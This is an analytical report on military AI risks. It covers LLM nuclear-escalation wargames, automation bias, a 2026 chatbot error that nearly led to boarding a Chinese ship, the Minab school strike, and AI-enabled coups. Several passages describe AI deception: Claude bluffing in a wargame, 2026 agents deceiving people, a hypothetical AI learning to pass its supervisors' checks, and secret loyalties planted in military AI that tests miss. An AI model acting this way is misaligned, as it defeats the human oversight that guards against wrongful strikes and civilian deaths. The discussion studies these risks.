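Two players choosing actions at random would reach 450 in more than 99 per cent of games of this length, because 6 of the 30 actions are at 450 or above. So the 95 per cent figure alone does not show that the models were especially prone to nuclear escalation.

Comparing individual decisions is fairer. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also chose such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 decisions, or 11 per cent. This upper limit is rough because the paper's counts are not fully consistent. The equivalent share in the benchmark is below 2 per cent. Including threats and warnings, the share is at least 41 per cent in the tournament and 8 to 23 per cent in the benchmark.

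The tournament's models were therefore still several times as likely to choose nuclear options. One reason is that a model in the tournament may be responding to a nuclear threat from the turn before, while a model in the benchmark recommends a single action and never faces the reply. The 30 actions also let the tournament's models escalate in small steps, each only slightly worse than the last.

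The models' incentives to escalate also differed. In the tournament, they played leaders who could win by taking territory, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for bravado and risk-taking. In the benchmark, they were advisers with nothing to win. Naming real countries may also have led the models to draw on those countries' actual policies. In a small sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

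Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. Researchers could find out by giving GPT-5.2 the tournament's scenarios as single questions, then adding the deadlines and the opponent one at a time.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Governments might also automate nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine set to launch automatically would do so regardless. The strategist Thomas Schelling's work suggests that a leader can gain from giving up control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

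The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Dead Hand system used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes threats more convincing. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Each participant read one of several versions of the warning. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones, and made people more willing to give in. There was also some evidence in all three samples that automated threats worked better than threats a person would carry out, but the results were inconsistent.

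Automation also had drawbacks for the country making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of parliament did not. If real politicians think the same way, they may underestimate one of the main dangers of such a system.

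These answers are about an imaginary crisis, and a government under real threat might behave differently. Still, they suggest that a state could have a reason to remove people from nuclear decisions even if it knew this was dangerous. Sensors and a simple program would be enough to do so, without general AI.

### What this means for advice to commanders

Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of them. A model could still influence a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely on a model's advice may follow it with little thought, which would be a passive loss of control.

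The rates of nuclear use in these studies should not be taken as forecasts, because a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and its users could ask follow-up questions or reject every option. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" in a small sample of escalation prompts, the models chose that answer 19 per cent of the time. Newer models have also surpassed those tested in both studies.

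The instability is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all eight models and other researchers have found it in different military simulations. It is also easy to miss, since an officer who asks once sees a single recommendation with a plausible argument and cannot know that the model might have recommended something else a minute later.

Asking a model the same question several times would help. If it gives its usual answer 84 per cent of the time, that answer will win a majority of five runs about 97 per cent of the time. Disagreement between runs also reveals unreliable advice, as when a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs and restraint in three. But a majority vote only identifies the model's usual answer, which may be wrong.

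Planners might also use models to play the enemy in exercises. A model that chooses nuclear options for North Korea three times as often as for the United States could be exaggerating the danger from North Korea or judging it correctly, and planners would need other evidence to tell which. The result of an exercise could also depend on which models they used. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without it.

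None of these results shows a model escaping human control. The models played assigned roles and chose from lists that researchers had written, and nobody tried to correct them or switch them off. Claude deceived its opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, whereas some of the agents in the 2026 incidents deceived real people outside their tests. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is the result most closely linked to the fear of losing control, because it shows that good behaviour in one setting may not last in another. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the same weakness in a superintelligence.

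The danger in these studies is bad advice, and an off switch offers little protection against it. A model's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike can do harm only if the commander follows it, and switching off the model after the launch will not stop the missiles.

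## Accidents and near-accidents with automated systems in armed forces

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because a chatbot was wrong about its cargo. The bad advice was of the kind seen in the simulations, but this case involved a real ship and real aircraft. Armed forces have had similar trouble with much simpler machines for decades, and those older cases give the most direct evidence on whether human approval protects people from a machine's errors.

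### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Ynetnews summarises CNN's account, which runs as follows:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered this intelligence into a chatbot.
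3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
5. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
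6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

The fourth step probably did the most to spread the error. An officer who would have doubted a chatbot's answer saw the kind of document officers are used to trusting, and the officials learned only when they investigated that AI had helped write it. The claim was also easy to believe because the United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions.

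The account rests on four unnamed sources. Schuler's (2026) *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* says that only two of them described the armed boarding party. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how careless the mistake was. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and that there is too little public evidence to tell whether boarding it would have led to a clash with China. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* overstates the account by referring to nuclear arms on board, whereas CNN's sources spoke of components.

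The Pentagon had not publicly confirmed the account by mid-November 2026. A defence official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. Since this is the department's policy, its failure to deny the story is weak evidence that the story is true. Two House Democrats cited the case when they asked the White House for a briefing at the end of October, but *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) indicates that they were still relying on press reports.

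Nobody has explained why the officials looked more closely, so it is unclear whether a routine safeguard caught the error, though very late, or the ship's crew and the boarding party were lucky that somebody was curious.

### Older cases

The table compares the ship case with older cases that official inquiries or histories describe in more detail. The Soviet launch system was not an accident, but it shows how a government tried to keep a person in an almost automatic process.

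| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile warning, 1979 | Displayed test data as a large Soviet attack | Checked satellites and radars, and found no missiles | About 6 minutes |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Reported five American missiles | The duty officer reported a false alarm | About 5 minutes |
| Soviet Dead Hand, from 1985 | Would release launch authority after signs of a nuclear attack | Officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch | Not public |
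| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | Classified the aircraft as a missile | The crew fired | About 1 minute |
| Patriot and US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a missile that did not exist, then fired | An officer readied the launchers, but nobody ordered them to fire | A few minutes at most |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified the cargo | Prepared to board, then checked the evidence | Probably hours or longer |

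On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (US General Accounting Office, 1981) describes how test data simulating such an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. The command later built a separate facility for tests, but in June 1980 a different fault, in a computer chip, caused two more false alarms.

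David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and unreliable, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false before ground radars could have checked it. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so it is uncertain whether a different report would have led to war.

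Petrov's judgement also makes sense statistically. Suppose that on any given night the chance of a real attack was one in a million and the chance of a false alarm was one in a thousand. An alarm would then be about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real, even if the satellites never missed an attack. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 10,000, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. An officer would then have less reason to dismiss an alarm, even though a mistake would be more dangerous.

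The Soviet Union built Dead Hand partly for fear that its leaders would decide too quickly to launch. According to Hoffman, they considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Leaders would have had to activate the system during a crisis, and officers in a bunker could then have launched command rockets to broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real. His argument is reasonable, but the officers would have had little information except the system's sensor readings and the silence of their superiors.

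### The Patriot attacks

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad, and the returning Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider view of the air traffic. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

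Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 without anyone deciding to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how an officer responded to an apparent missile by ordering a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was set to fire automatically, so readying them removed the last obstacle to firing. The officer was in the loop in that the missiles could not have launched without the order, but had not approved an attack.

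The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks for which the Army had prepared. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one loss per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test, but it is also two of the eleven targets engaged, or 18 per cent. When real enemies are rare, a system with a very low error rate can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

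### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually but not always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When it recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, even though other instruments showed that it was wrong. The students were not trained officers, but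 the tasks were easy and the correct information was in front of them.

Experience with AI may help, though people with only a little may trust it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from people or from AI. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off as knowledge increased further. Using a chatbot every day does not necessarily teach an analyst how it fails. Similarly, veteran intelligence officials told CNN they worry that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may trust them without enough scrutiny.

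One wrong decision does not prove that operators are biased towards trusting an automated system. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot's operators believed their system, but the operators could have died themselves if they had ignored a warning of a real missile. To show bias, investigators would need to know how often the system is right in similar conditions, and the Patriot's operators had no such record for Iraq.

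### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because their parts interact in complex ways nobody can fully foresee and because they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless separately can then combine. The Tornado's crew might have survived if its identification equipment had worked, if the battery had used narrower criteria, or if the battery's communications equipment had not been missing.

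Extra safeguards can make such a system more complex. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to US nuclear forces and found many more close calls than he had expected. Safeguards can also cause false alarms directly. Test data caused the 1979 alarm, although people run tests to make a warning system more reliable.

The ship case fits only half of the theory. The error passed through a complicated chain of people, databases and commands, but the chain was loose enough for someone to stop it. People can hold a report while they check it, which is not possible with a missile in flight. One purpose of military AI is to shorten the time between information and action, and one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". This would remove some of the time available to catch an error.

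Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, including US aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety record to constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Their research shows that some complex organisations are less prone to accidents than others. But carriers have years of practice with the same routines, and even good routines can break down in combat.

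In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, protecting a carrier in the Red Sea, fired at two of the carrier's own jets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that a network for sharing aircraft positions was down for about three hours earlier that evening. Investigators found that people wrongly believed this network and the identification equipment were working. The ship's systems labelled the returning jets "unknown". Within about a minute, the cruiser fired one missile at each jet, hitting one and missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The inquiry blamed the captain's decision, calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent", The Washington Times (2025) reports. A legal officer elsewhere in the group was among the first to notice that a supposed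 enemy missile was marked as friendly.

### When automation prevents human error

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and expected an air attack. An automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the passengers.

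Some automation has saved lives. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have had a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, for instance after fainting in a sharp turn. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Defenders of automation can point out that the Patriot became largely automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to calculate each interception.

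In these successes, the task is narrow, engineers can test the system thousands of times, and an unnecessary action does little harm, as when an F-16 climbs for a few seconds without needing to. These conditions hold much less well for deciding what an unknown ship is carrying or whether a blip is an enemy. The case for automation is therefore strong for avoiding collisions and weak for interpreting an adversary's intentions, though careful cross-checking by software could help there too.

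### How widely the Pentagon uses AI, and who checks it

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the AI Acceleration Strategy, which is meant to make the US military "AI-first". It covers battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and faster processing of intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a memo promised to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at all levels of classification.

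GenAI.mil is the main platform for general use, and staff can use it to do research, format documents and analyse images and video. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst in the ship case used it. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is over 40 per cent of the department's staff, but they averaged fewer than 80 prompts each, or at most about one every two days. Most users probably rely on it only occasionally. Even so, if one prompt in 100,000 produced a serious error that nobody noticed, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such errors.

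There is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Officials told CNN that different parts of the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different tools, with inconsistent instructions and safety standards. The Pentagon has general principles, which Schuler summarises as requiring AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, with people exercising appropriate judgement. But an analyst cannot tell from such principles whether to read the original manifest, and an officer who receives a report cannot tell from them whether a chatbot wrote it.

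In practice, the analyst, the analyst's superiors and the command that acts on a report share the duty to check it, and each may assume that another has done so. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who led an early Pentagon AI project, has said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that targeting declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. Faster software increases the number of reports that need checking, but not the number of people available to check them.

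Three senior Democratic senators asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship case and the reported use of outdated data in a strike on Iran (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Inspectors could establish several facts that the press could not, including which chatbot the analyst used and what prompted the late check.

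### When human approval works

People caught the errors before approving action in 1979 and 2026 because they could check the machine's output against evidence it had not produced. In 1979 the radar stations did not depend on the faulty display, and in 2026 the original intelligence about the ship still existed. Petrov had less evidence, but he knew the system's weaknesses and had a reason to doubt that a real attack would look like the one it reported. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and their only evidence was an unanswered electronic challenge and a screen showing a missile.

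A second approver adds little if both approvers rely on the same source. Two officers who each miss 10 per cent of errors might together miss as few as 1 per cent if they check different evidence, but they may miss the same 10 per cent if they read the same report. Likewise, two analysts who ask the same chatbot have not independently checked each other's work.

We cannot tell from the historical record how often human approval prevents a mistaken attack. A false warning that started a nuclear war would probably have left no one to record it, so we know only about the false warnings that people survived. Records of friendly aircraft being shot down have the opposite bias, because deaths lead to inquiries and a crew's correct decision to hold fire rarely does.

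### How general AI would change the problem

A general AI might make fewer mistakes than any of these machines. It could have compared the ship's manifest with export records and pointed out that the evidence was weak. But greater accuracy would make it harder to keep requiring human approval. Suppose the AI gives 100,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer who catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones will reject 1,049, of which 999 were good. About 95 per cent of the officer's objections would be mistakes, and a commander might conclude that the officer was the problem. Keeping the officer would still make sense if each missed error could start a war, while a mistaken rejection caused only a delay.

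General AI could also remove the independent evidence that people relied on in 1979. The same system might interpret the satellite data, summarise the intercepted messages, write the report and answer the officer's questions about it. Its fluent explanations for a recommendation would be useful if it were right, but could make a mistake more convincing. An armed force that wanted a real check would have to keep some sensors, records and analysts separate from the AI, and accept the expense and delay.

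The machines in the older cases had no goals of their own, and their errors were not designed to get past the people checking them. When sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a false alarm, the timing had nothing to do with how tired the duty officer was. A general AI with unintended goals could learn what its supervisors check and show them evidence that would pass. Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents deceived people, though not to get a military operation approved. Checking original sources would still help against a deceptive AI, but only if the AI could not alter them. Past accidents are weak evidence of how well officers would do against a machine that was trying to mislead them.

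## Evidence on civilians, regional wars and human security

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because somebody checked the original intelligence in time. Nobody made such a check before missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the attack killed 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. About three in ten of the school's 403 pupils died. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although many accounts describe a girls' school.

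US forces were using AI to help choose targets that day, so the attack has become the main test case for whether AI-assisted targeting endangers civilians.

### How the school became a target

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, though it does not directly create targets.

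The United States attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven helps make that pace possible by cutting hours or days of planning to minutes, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the attack, and most of what outsiders know comes from officials who described its findings anonymously to Bloomberg. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images going back almost a decade showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

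Three other failures made the old entry more dangerous. The government ordered an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. Some officers also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

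### What is known about AI's part

The claims about AI in this case have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Strong. A preliminary US finding and a UN mission agree, though Washington has not formally accepted blame |
| Outdated intelligence led to the mistake | Fairly strong. Accounts since March agree, and satellite images show the changes |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven to catch errors | Moderate. Unnamed officials described an unpublished inquiry |
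| Maven recommended the school as a target | Weak. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg |
| AI chose the school without a human decision | None. US commanders say people make the final decisions |

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. The later account is compatible with this, because relying on a program for a check it was never built to do is a human error. Everyone involved also has a reason to shift the blame, since a company wants to protect its product and an officer might prefer to blame software.

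The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. With AI, an army could act on many more outdated database entries in a day.

Analysts could have checked targets even at this pace. If rechecking a target with recent images took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Planners could have done much of this work before the war began. Palantir built a tool to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, but only after the attack came to light.

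An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. By late November the families still had no official findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a draft law that would require the Pentagon to give a House committee its report within 30 days of completing it. The law would not force an early release, because the Pentagon can say the investigation is still going on.

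The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on whether a person or a program overlooked the school.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

The best-known account of AI targeting in Gaza is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system, Lavender, that rated residents of Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said that about one in ten people in a sample had been marked wrongly, and that they often spent 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

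Another system alerted them when a targeted man had come home, and bombing him there often killed his family too. According to two of the officers, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. It has spoken more openly about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas people used to produce 50 in a year.

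If the officers' error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked, so this figure is not a death toll. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers' accounts support each other, but outsiders have not seen the system's records. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, but its figures do not show which attacks involved AI.

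### Whether better identification would save lives

Supporters of military AI argue that it could protect civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, of the US research organisation CNA, make a careful case for this in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). They studied how past attacks had killed civilians and proposed software to prevent the most common mistakes, for instance by warning that civilians had arrived since planners last looked, or by recognising the symbols that mark hospitals as protected.

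Minab is a good argument for such software. A program that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the walls and the playground, and it could have checked every target on the list without tiring as an analyst does. Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

There is only weak evidence that existing AI systems identify targets better than people do. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a rate of roughly 60 per cent for correct identification by AI. Army officers told Bloomberg in 2024 that people identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer versions may do much better, but no armed force has published a comparison of civilian deaths with and without AI.

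Better identification prevents only some civilian deaths. Suppose an army attacks 100 men at home, picks the wrong man 10 per cent of the time, and kills two bystanders in each attack. It kills 200 bystanders and 10 misidentified men, or 210 civilians. Halving the error rate would save five people. If a faster system halved the error rate but doubled the number of attacks, the total would rise to 410.

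At Minab, by contrast, correct identification could have saved everyone in the school. How much AI helps therefore depends on why civilians die. Software can reduce deaths from misidentified targets, but the deaths an army accepts in order to hit the right target depend on what commanders permit.

### A model of regional wars

Most wars involve smaller states or armed groups. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang question the common assumption that regional wars matter far less than war between great powers as a source of catastrophic risk from AI. They suggest that the two risks may be within a factor of ten of each other, but they don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot calculate the ratio.

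They use multiplicative models, which split a risk into factors and multiply them. The first describes a regional war that draws in great powers directly:

risk of great-power war = rate of regional wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share that somebody defuses)

The paper calls the result the probability of a great-power war given that a regional war has occurred. But the formula includes the rate of regional wars, so the result is the expected number of great-power wars over a period. The last factor, the share of dangerous cases that diplomats fail to defuse, deserves the most attention, because the risk doubles if that share rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

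The Cold War is the main evidence against the model, since dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. Between 1977 and 1984, US warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms. A separate study examined 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defend an ally, and in 41.4 per cent of them the adversary escalated anyway.

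The fact that no proxy war escalated into a superpower war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if each of 40 independent proxy wars had a 7 per cent chance of escalating, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that none did. AI could weaken the methods that leaders used to defuse crises, by leaving them seconds instead of hours to respond or by flooding them with fake videos, but it could also improve early warning. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk, but possibly only slightly.

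The second model covers indirect effects:

risk of great-power war = instability effect of regional wars × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that regional wars make no difference. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946. The dataset includes any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, so the count is a poor measure of how destructive the wars were, and it doesn't measure AI's part in them at all.

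Regional wars are also testing grounds for military AI. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up its development, and they cite a Ukrainian system that flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, because cheap drones now inflict extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and an advantage for the defender may discourage war.

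The third model is about terrorism:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

Its most striking data are about drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, then reached 260 in six months of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the rise began before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute it to that training. They also say that human skill, not AI, has spread so far. The figures show how quickly an armed group can adopt a cheap weapon, but they are not evidence that AI increased the attacks.

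Kempkey and colleagues call it "highly likely" that fighters and weapons from war zones will make terrorist attacks more successful as AI advances. They warn that such phrases express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so a highly likely change may still be tiny.

### From regional war to loss of control

The study describes three ways a regional war could make loss of control more harmful. First, a government losing ground puts an AI system into service before anyone has tested it properly. Second, a state that has lost officials and officers gives AI their work in intelligence, coordination and command, so a misaligned system gains information and authority. Third, when many AI systems and people are interacting in the middle of the fighting, investigators may not be able to see a failure, identify the system that caused it, or reach that system to stop it.

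Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study. There is little historical evidence of how war affects loss of control, and they decline to model it because numbers would give a false impression of precision. All three paths also require smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous.

Each path could also have the opposite effect. Commanders generally want weapons that behave predictably, so the pressure of war might make them reject an unreliable system. AI could strengthen a weak government's oversight if it helped officials instead of replacing them, and it could make failures easier to detect. The incidents of July 2026, which the study mentions, took place in tests run by wealthy organisations in peacetime. They show that loss of control can begin without a war, but not whether a war would make it worse.

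### Power without soldiers' consent

Governments that use force against their own people have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that automated forces could remove this need. If drones, robots and command software did the work of troops, a small group controlling them could stay in power even if nearly everyone else refused to cooperate.

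They describe three ways this could come about. A head of state could openly make military AI loyal to himself. Someone at an AI developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

Automation matters because it reduces the number of people who could refuse. If a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, exposure is almost certain. With 20 technicians, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent. People in a plot influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but a smaller group is still easier to select and watch.

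The strongest objection is that a ruler who relied on machines would still need consent, but from different people. People build, arm, fuel and repair drones, and run the power stations and networks that drones depend on. A ruler would need thousands of these people to cooperate for months, and existing human armies would still outnumber and outgun the robots.

This objection is a good reason to think that such a takeover is impossible with today's forces. It is less reassuring about the future, because a coup may need only enough force to hold a few buildings in a capital for several days, which is less than it takes to win a war. The mechanics who prepared the drones need not know what they were for. If machines could also maintain themselves, the objection would fail completely.

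No coup has yet depended on automated forces, so the argument remains theoretical. Solving alignment would not help, because the argument concerns AI that obeys perfectly. Developers could train military AI to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as a soldier should, but a system that may refuse its commander is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong. An alternative is to require people from several institutions to approve any large domestic use of force, although a ruler who already controlled those institutions could get round this.

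### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls discussion of existential risk speculative and contrasts it with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.

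*Humanity in the Age of AI* also claims that nothing an existential catastrophe would require has appeared in 60 years. That claim was easier to defend in December 2025 than in 2026, when companies reported that AI did a substantial share of their research and AI agents deceived outsiders. These events fall well short of a catastrophe, but they are early forms of AI that improves AI and AI that schemes, both of which the critics said were absent.

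*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a similar complaint in *Nature*, asks why people shouldn't worry about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Whether people can worry about both at once is partly an empirical question.

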